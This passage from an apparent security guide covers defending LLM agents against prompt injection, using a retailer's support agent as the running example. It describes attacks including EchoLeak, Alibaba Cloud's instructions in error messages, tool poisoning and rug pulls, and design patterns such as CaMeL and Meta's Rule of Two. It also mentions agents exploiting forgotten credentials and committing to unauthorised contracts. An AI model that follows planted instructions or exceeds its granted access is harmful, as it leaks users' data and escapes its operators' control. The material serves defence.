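Some services don't support permissions this narrow. An older billing system, for example, may offer only "read" and "full access". The retailer can then put a small program in front of it that holds the full-access credential and forwards only the requests listed in the table. This keeps the agent's access narrow, but an attacker who breaks into the program gets full access to the billing system, so the program needs careful protection too.

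The table also covers only the credentials the retailer intends the agent to have. NIST warns that even an agent with strict limits may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access. The team should therefore remove old credentials from any files the agent can read, including passwords that colleagues pasted into tickets.

### Setting permissions automatically

The retailer can write its table by hand because the agent has one job and a few tools. Booth and colleagues ask how anyone can establish least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". A personal assistant connected to someone's email, files, calendar and bank is one such agent, and its owner is unlikely to be a security engineer.

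*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that works out how a service's permissions relate to each other and to the tool calls they allow. For example, permission to manage a mailbox includes permission to read it, so an agent that only has to find a message should get only permission to read. When the agent needs a new permission, the system prompts the user, much as a phone prompts its owner before letting an app use the camera. Ordinary software then enforces the user's answer, so a model's mistake can't give the agent more access.

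Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on artificial tasks based on ten popular applications. It added 1% to 6% to an ordinary agent's running time and kept permissions narrower than a comparison system in which a language model chose them.

These results suggest that speed is not a good reason to give an agent broad access. But the tasks were artificial, and the method can't divide permissions more finely than the service does. If a mail service's narrowest permission is to read every message, an agent that needs one message will be able to read them all. An attacker can also change which permissions a task needs. If a planted instruction leads the agent to plan an email to a stranger, the smallest set of permissions for that plan includes sending the email, and only the user can stop it, by refusing permission. NIST warns that people who see too many permission requests start approving them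 automatically.

### Harmful actions within the rules

Permissions limit what an agent can reach, but they don't ensure that a permitted action is a good idea. The support agent could have a valid token and stay within its limits but still book a call for five in the morning when the customer asked for five in the evening.

An attacker can also obtain data without breaking any of the permissions in the table. If someone has broken into a customer's email account, they can open a ticket from it asking the retailer to confirm the delivery address for the next order. The agent is allowed to read this customer's record and to email the address on the account, so it sends the customer's home address to the intruder.

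The retailer could prevent this by forbidding the agent to include addresses in emails, and perhaps it should. But each such rule removes something that honest customers ask for, and an agent with no useful permissions is useless. The retailer also has to control which text can lead the agent to use the permissions it still has.

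## Keeping untrusted content from triggering consequential actions

Permissions alone don't control which text an agent acts on. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, is an AI assistant for office work that answers an employee's questions using the emails, chats and files the employee is allowed to open. In June 2025 the company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a security flaw that let an outsider's email make Copilot leak some of that material without the employee clicking anything. According to Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), an attacker could have extracted chat histories, documents and content from SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service.

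In EchoLeak, the boundary between text from outside the company and data inside it failed. The researchers quoted in TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* say that an email from outside "should not be able to relate to privileged data". Access checks on the files couldn't prevent this, because Copilot was using the access of an employee who was allowed to open them. Willison (2025) calls EchoLeak another example of the lethal trifecta.

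Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft rated the flaw critical but told customers they didn't need to do anything. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that, according to Microsoft, nobody had exploited it in real attacks. A retailer that builds its own agent has to find and fix such flaws itself.

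### Instructions from a legitimate supplier

Untrusted content can come from a vendor's official tool. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes a developer whose AI agent was running ordinary queries through Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool. After about an hour, some queries began to return errors with a long English text written for the agent. The text contained a request for information the queries didn't need: the computer's login name and public internet address, the developer's email address, the location of the project's code, the agent's task, the instructions it was following and the tools it could use.

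On 2 December 2026, Alibaba Cloud confirmed it had sent the text as a measure against suspected automated abuse. It said an agent's frequent calls had triggered the measure and that it would have used the details only for security. In future, it will take such measures only when it has conclusive evidence of malicious use, and it will no longer send them as prompts.

This explanation doesn't account for why the developer could also trigger the text with a single request. The earlier hour of heavy use may have changed how Alibaba treated that developer's later requests, but nobody has established this. The developer didn't provide the information, and The Hacker News found no evidence that any agent had. Alibaba has not said whether it received any.

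The developer had also checked that the connection used a valid certificate for Alibaba's domain. A certificate shows who sent a response, but not whether its instructions are safe to follow. Replies from the scheduling company to the retailer's agent could also contain unsafe instructions, even if the company is honest and the connection is secure.

### What instructions and filters can't guarantee

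The easiest defence is to add a line to the agent's standing instructions telling it to ignore requests like Alibaba's. The retailer could also mark the ticket as data, or buy a filter that scans each ticket for signs of an attack. David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction.

Without an equivalent of the fix for SQL injection, each of these defences only lowers the chance that an attack succeeds. Suppose a filter and a well-instructed model together stop 99% of attempts. If an attacker sends 100 differently worded tickets, and each has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is

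1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Attackers can learn from failed attempts, so real attempts are not independent. A defence that would be excellent against random errors can therefore be weak against a patient attacker.

How well these defences work also depends on the model. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026) found that rewriting retrieved text before the agent reads it generally worked better than a commonly used filter. But a defence that halved successful attacks on one model could provide no benefit on another. The samples were small and didn't include customer service, but the retailer could still lose some of its protection by changing models, even if its instructions stayed the same.

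David C fears that prompt injection will repeat the history of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010 and became rare only after a decade of breaches led to safer defaults. David C therefore wants designers to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to every tool the model can call. A simple rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista is that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. The trust rule in the retailer's data map is based on the same idea.

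### The case for external controls

According to AWS, the most important architectural principle for securing agents is to put fixed controls outside the model. A model's output is probabilistic, so it may refuse a harmful request once and carry it out later. Developers can tell the model to respect a limit, but it can't reliably enforce one. Trying to write instructions that cover every danger also works against the reason for using an agent, which is its ability to adapt to situations nobody foresaw.

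AWS therefore recommends putting the agent in a "security box", which sits outside the agent and applies fixed rules to every interaction between the agent and the rest of the world. Full coverage is easy to lose. If the retailer checks every email and refund but a developer later adds a web search tool that bypasses the checks, planted text can make the agent leak data through its search queries.

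The controls also need to be detailed enough to be useful. AWS's product can inspect the individual inputs to a tool call, so it could allow a refund but reject an excessive amount. AWS adds filters inside the box as an extra layer, and thinks specialised agents may eventually replace some of the fixed rules. Such an agent might handle unusual cases better, but if it reads untrusted text, an attacker can try to manipulate it too.

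Fixed rules can still allow unauthorised actions. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice agent that finds a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount may both be within the rules, but the renewal is a new contract that nobody authorised. OpenAI recommends limiting the agent's authority to its task and requiring separate approval for new commitments, though whoever sets the rules still has to foresee that a payment can also create a contract.

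Controls on outgoing actions also can't undo what the agent has read. In another of OpenAI's examples, an agent reads sensitive customer cases and drafts replies for a person to approve. The approval step covers the reply, but the agent has already read the records and might disclose them through another action it is allowed to take. The retailer therefore also has to decide which model reads which text, and when.

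### Six ways to isolate untrusted text

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. The researchers, from universities and companies including ETH Zurich, IBM and Google, doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with current models. Their designs gain security by limiting the tasks an agent can do.

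In the **action-selector pattern**, the model responds to a request by choosing an action from a fixed list, and it never receives the result. A support chatbot, for example, might be able to send customers a link to their last order or direct them to their password settings. Malicious text can still influence which action the model chooses, so every action has to be safe for anyone who might trigger it. Developers also have to foresee each kind of request, and the model can't use one action's result to choose the next.

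In the **plan-then-execute pattern**, the model commits to a list of tool calls before it sees any of their results. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, the assistant plans to read the calendar and then email the boss's address. Text hidden in a calendar entry can't add another call, but it can change what the email says. Hidden text can do more harm if the planned tools are broad. For example, an agent that has committed only to finding and moving files could still move confidential ones to a public folder. The agent also can't change its plan if a result is surprising, and the pattern doesn't protect against a malicious original request.

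**Map-reduce** suits large numbers of documents. A separate model call reads each document and returns a tightly restricted answer, such as yes or no. Ordinary code or another model then combines the answers. An agent collecting this month's invoices could use one call per file to ask whether the file is an invoice. An attacker could get a malicious file counted as an invoice, as they could with a fake invoice, but the file can't affect how the agent treats other files. The restricted answers leave out nuance, and no single call can compare two documents.

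Willison proposed the **dual-model pattern** in 2023. A privileged model plans the work and uses tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's output by a placeholder, which ordinary software replaces with the real value when calling a tool. Untrusted text can still corrupt that value. If the quarantined model extracts an email address, it may return the attacker's, and if it drafts a reply, it may include sensitive data from its own context. Because the privileged model sees only the placeholder, it can't detect either problem or adapt its plan to what the text says.

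In the **code-then-execute pattern**, the model writes a complete program before any untrusted data arrives. A program can do more than a fixed list of calls. For example, it can email each of a user's regular collaborators without the model knowing in advance how many there are. Untrusted text can still affect the values the program handles, including the content of those emails. An agent that analyses a database this way also cannot check whether its results answer the question.

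**Context minimisation** removes text from the context once the model has used it. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to give a large discount. The model turns the message into a database search, and the program deletes the message before the model writes its answer. The message can still influence the search. An instruction may also survive if the model passes on a summary in its own words, so a form with fixed fields is safer. The answer also can't reflect any details the program has deleted, such as the customer's remark that they need the car by Friday.

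Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining patterns, since no single one is likely to cover every threat. They use the patterns to design agents for ten types of application, including a customer-service chatbot, and show where an attack would stop. They don't test these designs experimentally or measure how much useful work each agent would still do.

### CaMeL: tracking where each value came from

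*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, 2025) implements the code-then-execute pattern in a system called CaMeL. An attacker can still corrupt the data even when the plan is kept separate from it, so CaMeL also tracks where each value came from. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the parts of CaMeL and builds on it.

Suppose a support worker asks an assistant of this kind to email a customer the call time that the scheduling company has confirmed.

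1. The privileged model reads the worker's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python. The plan is to fetch the scheduler's reply, extract the time, look up the customer's address and send the email.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan. It fetches the reply without showing it to the privileged model.
3. The quarantined model extracts the time from the reply. The interpreter stores the result with a tag, called a capability, that records where the value came from and who may read it.
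4. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the tool call and the tags on its inputs against a policy. In this case the policy requires the address to come from the customer's account.

If the plan mistakenly took an address from the scheduler's reply, the tag would show its source and the policy would block the email. The customer would still receive a wrong time if the reply contained one, because CaMeL controls where a value can go and what it can affect but doesn't check whether it is true.

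*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives a mathematical guarantee for a small formal language whose labels can represent CaMeL's tags. In simplified form, let P(t, u) be everything a program labels as trusted after running on trusted inputs t and untrusted inputs u. Then

P(t, u) = P(t, u′)

for any two sets of untrusted inputs u and u′. However an attacker rewrites the untrusted text, nothing with a trusted label changes. The guarantee depends on correct labels. If a developer labels customers' notes to the courier as trusted because they are in the retailer's own database, the equation allows those notes to influence anything.

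Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated tasks with planted attacks. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Later results on cheaper models are less favourable. In *AutoDojo* (2026), GPT-4o-mini appears to have completed about 26% of tasks with CaMeL and 67% without it. Across five models, completion with CaMeL seems to have ranged from about 26% to 53%.

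CaMeL also makes a model process more text. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that it used about 2.8 times as many input tokens as an undefended agent on the median task, the most of any defence it compared. *CapLite* (2026), a study of small models, reports about 3.3 times as many tokens per task with CaMeL as without a defence (93,700 versus 28,000). Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded against CaMeL in that study.

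Three other defences completed more tasks under attack but let through between 214 and 676 attacks. The study's own system, also called CapLite, stopped every attack and completed as many tasks as CaMeL with less than a fifth of the tokens. Its completion rate was still about 6 to 12 percentage points lower than those of the three less secure defences. So a more efficient design can remove much of the extra processing, but the loss of usefulness is harder to avoid.

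*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) nevertheless calls CaMeL's effect on usefulness comparatively modest and expects it to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. That is plausible, since the privileged model has to write a working program without seeing the data. A company should measure the loss of usefulness with the model it intends to use, because results for small models may not apply to the strongest ones.

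*Can CaMeLs Talk?* is mainly about injections that pass from one agent to another. CaMeL trusts the request that starts a task. If one agent turns a stranger's email into a request for a second agent, the second may trust text that an attacker influenced. The retailer has this problem from the start because its requests come from strangers. If the privileged model read a ticket and wrote the plan, an attacker could use the ticket to influence the plan.

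### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simpler test that a team can apply to almost any agent. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrusted inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

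An agent that needs all three properties in the same session should work only under supervision, through human approval or some other reliable check. A session lasts until the agent restarts with a fresh context. Meta's rule is partly based on Willison's trifecta, but its property C covers any change the agent can make, including the fraudulent refund that the trifecta doesn't cover.

Meta gives the example of an assistant that reads a user's email and sends replies. The developers could limit it to messages from trusted senders, which removes untrusted input (A). They could give it a test mailbox with no real data, which removes access to private data (B). Or they could require approval before it writes to anyone except trusted recipients, which restricts external communication (C). Any of these would stop a malicious email from making the assistant send private data to an attacker, but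 each limits what the assistant can do in a different way.

An agent can also change its combination of properties during a session. It might search the web without access to private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The rule prevents an attack from progressing from untrusted text, through private data or sensitive systems, to an outside effect.

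This defense can fail if a team considers only one session at a time, because a false note saved to memory in one session can carry an attack into another. The team should therefore treat saved notes as untrusted input unless it has controlled what goes into them. The email example also assumes that nobody has taken over a trusted sender's account.

Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and other security measures. The rule doesn't address an agent's ordinary mistakes, and an agent that follows it can still give a user false information. Meta also acknowledges that people may confirm a warning without reading it.

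The retailer's original agent has all three properties, so under Meta's rule it shouldn't handle tickets without a person checking its actions.

### Signing every request

Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Authenticated Workflows*, propose checking every request that crosses a boundary between an agent, its tools, its data and its context. The program making a request attaches a policy and a cryptographic signature:

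request = (inputs, policy, signature), with signature = Sign(K, inputs + policy),

where K is the program's secret key and + means the two are joined together. The receiving program checks the signature, confirms that nobody has swapped the policy, and tests whether the policy allows the action. It also applies the receiving service's own rules, so the action has to satisfy both sets.

A program can also sign a statement that it has completed a step, and a later step can require that statement. For example, the email tool could block any message telling a customer that their refund is on its way until it receives a signed confirmation from billing. A planted instruction could still cause the model to try to announce a refund that never happened, but the tool would not send the email.

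Rajagopalan and Rao prove that their system enforces its policies under three assumptions: attackers can't forge signatures without the keys; the central services that store identities, policies and logs are trustworthy; and the programs that perform the checks work correctly, and an agent can't bypass them. The third assumption is similar to AWS's requirement that every interaction pass through the security box.

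The proof also takes the policies as given, and the company using the system has to write them. As with DPoP, a manipulated agent's own program will sign a harmful request, so only the policy can stop it. If the company forgets to write a policy for a tool, the system adds no restriction on that tool.

In the authors' own tests, the system blocked every attack in 174 test cases and no legitimate requests. The cases covered 11 kinds of attack, and the total includes repeats with different agent software. Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, which develops the technology. The tests show that the system enforced its policies, but they didn't measure how often an ordinary company would write policies strict enough to stop attacks without blocking useful work.

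Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. The checks took less than a millisecond for a local tool call. If the company added a check by a language model, that took 150 to 500 milliseconds.

### A design for the support workflow

The support agent's permissions already prevent many attacks, since it can email only the customer's own address and can't refund more than the overcharge. But the model still writes the emails after reading the ticket. If a customer forwards a suspicious message and asks whether it is genuine, text in that message could lead the agent to reply with a false payment link. The customer would have good reason to trust the link because it came from the retailer.

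To prevent this, the retailer can combine the action-selector pattern with context minimisation and a quarantined model. The quarantined model has no tools. It reads the ticket and fills in a short form that lists five kinds of request, such as checking for a double charge or booking a call, and it can tick more than one. The form also has a field for an order number and a choice of call times, but no space for free text.

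Ordinary code checks that the order belongs to the customer who sent the ticket, then runs a fixed procedure for each request. For the double charge, it compares the payments, refunds £40 and books a call after five. It accepts only a time and a booking number in the expected format from the scheduler's reply. A separate writer model then drafts the email from the form and the results, without seeing the ticket or the rest of the scheduler's reply. If the ticket doesn't fit the form, the code sends it to staff.

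| Part of the design | What it reads | What it can do | What a malicious ticket can still influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader model | The ticket | Fill in the form | Any choice on the form |
| Ordinary code | The form, this customer's records and the scheduler's replies | Issue refunds, book calls and send the finished email | Which fixed procedures run, and for which of this customer's orders |
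| Writer model | The form and the results | Draft the email | The content of the email, but only through choices on the form |
| Support staff | Tickets that don't fit the form | Handle the request themselves | What the staff believe |

An attacker who completely controls the reader model can only choose how it fills in the form. If a customer has ten orders and there are 20 call times, there are at most 2⁵ × 10 × 20 = 6,400 valid forms, whereas there is no practical limit to what free text could tell the original agent to do. The team can test the five procedures separately and then check the combinations that affect each other, instead of testing every form.

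The design also fits Meta's rule better. The reader model receives untrusted input but has no private records or tools. The code can read records and act, but it receives only valid form entries. The writer model receives private data but never the ticket, and it can't send anything itself. To keep memory from carrying untrusted text between these parts, the program saves only form entries, such as a preference for evening calls, and never the customer's own words.

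The retailer gives up much of the flexibility that made an agent attractive. The system is now close to a conventional application with a language model at each end. It can still handle a ticket that asks for both a refund and an evening call. If the customer also wants to change their address, a person has to do that because the form has no option for it. Before building the system, the team should try the form on old tickets and count how many it covers. If most of them still need staff, the retailer may do better with its ordinary refund page.

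In return, the design costs less to run. It handles the double-charge ticket with two model calls instead of the original agent's five, and neither call involves a growing context. It also doesn't need the request-signing system, as long as the code waits for billing to confirm a refund before announcing it.

CaMeL would work better for tickets that go to staff than for those the program handles alone. A support worker could read an unusual ticket and write a request in their own words, which would give CaMeL the trusted starting point it needs. Pasting the ticket into the request would remove that protection. The retailer would also have to decide whether the time saved justifies the extra tokens and the tasks that CaMeL fails to complete.

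Some threats remain. A customer can falsely claim that a parcel never arrived, and billing records can't disprove it. Someone else's text inside a forwarded message could still lead the reader model to request a call the customer didn't want. The reader model can also misunderstand an honest ticket, although it can't book a call outside office hours if the form lists only those hours. An attacker could overwhelm the staff with thousands of odd tickets. The full text of every ticket also still reaches the company that runs the reader model.

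The design also does little about faults in the scheduler. The code can reject a reply in the wrong format, but it can't check whether the company booked the call or what the company did with the customer's phone number.

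## Choosing and checking third-party tools

The retailer can't see what the scheduling company does with a booking, but it can decide whether to use the company's tool server, and on what terms. A tool server adds more to the workflow than the function the team wanted.

| What the team takes on | In the scheduler's case | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The program that books calls | A flaw lets an outsider read other people's bookings. |
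| Tool descriptions | The text that explains the booking tool to a model | The text contains instructions, which the model reads before any customer writes in. |
| Results | The confirmation of a booking | The reply carries text from somebody else. |
| Updates | New versions of all of these | A safe tool becomes unsafe after approval. |
| Access to data | Names, phone numbers and call times | The company loses the data or passes it on. |

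How much a team can inspect depends on where the server runs. Some tool servers are packages that a team installs on its own computers. Padilla (2026) explains in *Exposed by Design* that these packages run under the user's identity and can reach the user's files. Other servers, like the scheduler, run on the supplier's computers. They can't open the retailer's files, but the supplier can replace the code at any time without customers noticing.

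### How an approved tool can change

An agent's program fetches a list of tools and their descriptions when it connects to a tool server. The server can change that list after somebody has approved it. Unless the program compares the new list with the approved one, the new descriptions go straight into the model's context.

Security researchers call it a "rug pull" when a server's owner gets consent for a harmless tool and then deliberately alters it. Most changes to tools are probably innocent, but PromptArmor's study of connectors found that they are common.

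A tool's code can change while its description stays the same. In September 2025 the security company Snyk reported that version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp, a tool server for sending email, was adding a hidden recipient to outgoing messages. According to Chu, an attacker received copies of users' emails for an extended period before anyone noticed. A company that had approved the package without specifying a version had in effect approved version 1.0.16 too.

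Tools can change even faster on the web. WebMCP is a new protocol that lets websites offer tools directly to visiting agents. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found in simulated tasks that a compromised script from another company on the same page, such as advertising code, could alter the list of tools during a session. When the script replaced a genuine tool, the task usually failed, which might alert the user. When it added a tool with a misleading description, agents still completed more than 80% of tasks, so the user would have little reason to suspect anything. Lee and colleagues recommend tying each tool's identity to its source and logging every change to the list. The retailer's agent doesn't visit websites, so it can avoid this risk.

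### The Invariant Labs demonstration

On 1 April 2025, Invariant Labs described an attack it named tool poisoning, in which a tool's description contains instructions for the model (*MCP Security Notification*, 2025). Downes (2025), in a summary also titled *MCP Security Notification*, wrote that a user's private keys could end up in an attacker's email as a result. Invariant Labs listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Zapier and the coding tool Cursor among the providers and products at risk.

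The demonstration showed that a tool description can be more than documentation. The model reads the full text, but users typically don't see all of it, so what a person approves may be quite different from what the model receives. Ten days later the company released a scanner, announced in *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025), that looks for poisoned descriptions and for tools that change after approval.

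MCP's maintainers now publish a page of security best practices (cited in the threat catalogue *MCP-38*, 2026). But *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes OAuth in MCP as optional and inconsistently adopted. It also says the protocol leaves most security enforcement to each server, including checking inputs and keeping one tool's powers separate from another's.

OAuth wouldn't have stopped the attack anyway, because it controls who may connect and doesn't check whether a tool description is safe to read. Chu reports that the researchers Li and Gao propose having servers exchange authenticated lists of tools. This would reveal tampering by an outsider, but a malicious owner could still authenticate a poisoned list. Somebody would also have to decide which owners to trust. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) argues that the emerging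 safeguards for MCP depend on coordination that doesn't yet exist between institutions.

### Flaws in honest servers

A tool server can be dangerous without being malicious. In *Unsafe by Flow*, Hou, Zhao and Wang (2026) looked for two kinds of mistake by honest developers. In one, text from whoever calls the tool reaches a sensitive operation, such as running a command or opening a file. In the other, outside content or internal secrets end up in the tool's result, where the model reads them.

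Their program traced these flows through the source code of 15,452 tool servers and flagged 549 groups of suspicious paths. The researchers reviewed the results by hand and confirmed 118 unsafe paths in 87 servers, about 0.6% of the total. The true share of flawed servers must be higher, because the study left out most login and permission problems and could confirm only what the program had flagged.

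In a broader study, Zha and colleagues used a language model and fixed checks to examine 10,121 servers offering 90,200 tools, which produced 27,123 reports of possible flaws. They tried to reproduce 150 of these reports, from a sample of 100 servers, and confirmed 124. One server can account for many reports, and nobody has tested the other 26,973 reports, so the results don't show that most servers are flawed.

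Their most useful finding is that some tools are dangerous only in combination. Of the 150 reports, 20 involved a chain of tools on the same server, and the researchers confirmed 19 of them. When they ran only the last tool in each chain, none of the 19 harmful effects occurred. In one example, a tool that ran commands rejected dangerous ones by their wording but didn't check the contents of files, and another tool could write files. A reviewer who tested each tool separately could have approved both.

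Both studies examined source code, which may differ from what a company runs. In July 2026, Padilla, an independent researcher, tested 414 live servers out of 640 tool servers confirmed on the public internet and found 68 reportable vulnerabilities. Of the servers tested, 91.8% had no OAuth login. The share among all servers may be lower, because servers without a login are easier for an outsider to test. Some servers also don't need a login because they offer only public information.

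Of 464 servers that Padilla found in one round, 41.6% had disappeared three days later. Some of their owners may have been fixing a problem, but a business can't run its customer calls on a service that might disappear within days.

Public records contain few of these flaws. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) validated 24 vulnerabilities, 14 of them critical, and *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) collected 53 across 45 servers. People are more likely to report serious flaws, so the first dataset doesn't show that most flaws are critical. Because there are so few entries for so many servers, the absence of recorded flaws is weak evidence that a server is safe.

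### How many tools are malicious?

Chu's survey reports that 43% of tool servers have flaws in their OAuth login, 43% are open to command injection, 33% have unrestricted outgoing network access and 5% have poisoned descriptions. Chu attributes these figures to *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) and warns that they are preliminary. That paper examines the MCP landscape and its potential risks. According to Padilla, who reviewed the earlier research, it contains no measurements of deployed systems.

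Chu also reports that researchers found 47 malicious tool servers on public registries. The cited paper, *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), states that it doesn't cover MCP servers, and it gives a different count for a different kind of software. Chu gets a third figure wrong too, saying that a survey by Hasan and colleagues covered more than 200 servers, when it covered 1,899, according to *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (2026). A buyer shouldn't rely on any of these numbers without finding their real source. Chu's argument that attacks on agents are new doesn't depend on them.

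Liu and colleagues studied skills, which are packages of written instructions and helper scripts that extend an agent. Skills run on the user's computer with the user's privileges, so a malicious one can do at least as much harm as a malicious tool server. The researchers collected 98,380 skills from two registries in January 2026 and flagged 4,287 that contained suspicious patterns. They ran the flagged skills in isolated environments containing fake credentials, then reviewed the ones that misbehaved. They confirmed 157 as malicious, about one in 630 of all the skills collected. A single actor who impersonated known brands had produced more than half of the malicious skills.

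Other registries have fared much worse. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a March report by Cisco that one campaign had planted more than 800 malicious skills in the ClawHub registry, about 20% of its contents. So the risk of downloading from any one registry can differ greatly from the average across registries.

Scanners alone aren't enough to check third-party tools. Hou and colleagues tested four existing scanners on 32 known vulnerabilities in tool servers, and each found between 1 and 11. The researchers' own program found 30. For malicious skills, *MalSkillBench* (2026) reports that one scanner caught only 8.7%. Another caught 84%, but about 43% of its warnings were false alarms. A team that uses a scanner still needs somebody to review the warnings, and shouldn't assume a tool is safe because the scanner found nothing.

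### Ordinary and hardened servers

Hao and Tan (2026) tested how much damage common design mistakes in tool servers can do in *MCP Pitfall Lab*. They built three workflows, for email, documents and cryptocurrency, and placed attacks in tool descriptions, malicious servers or images. Of 2,579 completed runs, 31.9% ended in a leak or an unauthorised action. Attacks in images succeeded most often (38.7%) and those in tool descriptions least often (22.6%). All four models were older OpenAI models, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini, so the rates may not apply to current models.

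In a separate and much smaller experiment, Hao and Tan compared ordinary servers with hardened ones. To harden the servers, they removed instructions from the tool descriptions, restricted destinations to an approved list, made the servers check sensitive inputs and added logs. These changes took an average of 27 lines of code per server.

| Workflow | Successful attacks, ordinary server | Successful attacks, hardened server |
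|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency | 75% | 50% |
| Email | 33% | 0% |
| Documents | 8% | 25% |

The experiment had only 36 runs per workflow, so the increase for documents could be due to chance. But an automated code check had found no remaining weaknesses in any of the hardened servers, including the one where a quarter of attacks succeeded, so a clean result from such a check is a poor substitute for testing the finished workflow with attacks.

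Another small test shows why it helps if the server restricts where messages can be sent. An image named a chat channel chosen by an attacker. With the ordinary server, the agent posted its message to that channel in all five runs. With the hardened server, it still posted a message every time, but never to the attacker's channel.

### Checking the scheduler

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a registry of trusted components and an approved list of tools and versions. The reliability of such a list depends on the checks behind it, and those that take the least effort come first.

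The retailer should ask whether it needs the scheduling company's tool server at all. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* cites research on 116 official tool servers, 89% of which relied at least partly on an existing interface for ordinary programs. If the scheduling company has such an interface, the retailer's developers can connect their own booking tool to it and write the tool's description themselves. This keeps the scheduling company's descriptions out of the context, but its replies and its handling of customers' phone numbers remain risks.

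**Origin.** If the company offers only a tool server, the retailer must confirm that the server belongs to the company. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn about "squatting", where someone publishes a malicious tool under a legitimate tool's name or a similar one. The retailer should take the server's address from its contract with the company instead of searching a public registry. It should also ask who maintains the server, since *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) classed more than half of 8,401 projects as low-value or abandoned. Knowing the origin doesn't help if someone has broken into the company, or if the company itself sends instructions to agents, as Alibaba Cloud did.

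**Permissions.** The servers Zha and colleagues examined averaged about nine tools each, which gives 9 × 8 = 72 ways to run one tool and then a different one. The support workflow needs only two of the scheduler's tools, one that lists free times and one that books a call. Blocking the rest leaves two such sequences to review. This check can't stop the scheduling company from misusing the details it receives with each booking. The reviewer still has to consider how the scheduler's tools might combine with the retailer's own.

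**Fixed versions.** A team can record the exact version of any package it runs on its own computers, along with a hash, a short value calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. The team's software then refuses any copy with a different hash. This fixes the version only if the package doesn't download more code when it runs. In *MalSkillBench*, 607 of 703 malicious skills found in public use contained instructions for the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first.

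The retailer can't fix the scheduler's code, which runs on the company's computers, but it can fix what the server says it offers. On approval, the retailer's program stores

h₀ = H(tool names + descriptions + permitted inputs),

where H is the hash function and + means the texts are joined together. It repeats the calculation at every connection and stops making bookings if the result is no longer h₀. A change like the one in postmark-mcp could get past this check if the tool's description stayed the same. Fixed versions also keep their old flaws, so somebody has to watch for security updates and approve them promptly.

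The retailer keeps an approved list that records the scheduler's address, its two permitted tools, the value h₀, the date of the review and the person responsible. The program around the model connects only to what is on the list. This prevents a developer from adding a tool without review and the model from choosing a tool with a similar name. But the list also makes any mistake by the reviewer look officially approved.

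**Isolation.** A team should run an installed package in a sandbox, with no credentials except its own and network access only to the addresses it needs. The scheduler already runs elsewhere, and in the retailer's design only ordinary code communicates with it, so its tool descriptions never reach a model. Isolation works less well for a tool that legitimately handles sensitive data. A sandbox might not have stopped postmark-mcp, because an email tool has to read messages and send them to people outside the company.

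Software companies use a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a product and their versions. When someone announces a flaw in a component, the list shows which products contain it. Chu proposes an agent bill of materials that adds the model, the standing instructions, the starting contents of memory and each tool server's permissions. It is not yet a standard, but the retailer could keep the same information in a spreadsheet.

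An inventory of tool names and versions doesn't show whether a tool is well designed. In Hao and Tan's test, such an inventory detected none of 12 known weaknesses. A fuller inventory that also recorded descriptions, sensitive inputs and security checks detected all 12, but it raised false alarms in 9 of the 12 cases without a weakness. Neither inventory could show whether data had passed from one tool to another. That requires a record of the agent's run. The retailer's inventory will also miss the scheduling company's suppliers unless that company discloses them.

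**Each change requires a new review.** Suppose the scheduling company adds a required field for the reason for the call. The hash changes, bookings stop, and the person responsible compares the new list of tools with the old one. They could fill the field with a fixed phrase such as "billing question", so that no customer's complaint reaches the scheduling company, or they could look for another supplier. Until they decide, staff have to book calls by hand.

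Changes on the retailer's side also need a review. A new tool from another supplier can combine with the scheduler in ways nobody considered, even if the scheduler hasn't changed. To keep these reviews quick, the program should show the reviewer only what has changed.

Some changes can't be detected by comparing a tool with its earlier version. The scheduling company could start sharing phone numbers with a marketing partner without changing its tools, descriptions or replies. The contract can require the company to give notice, but the retailer would have to rely on the company to comply.

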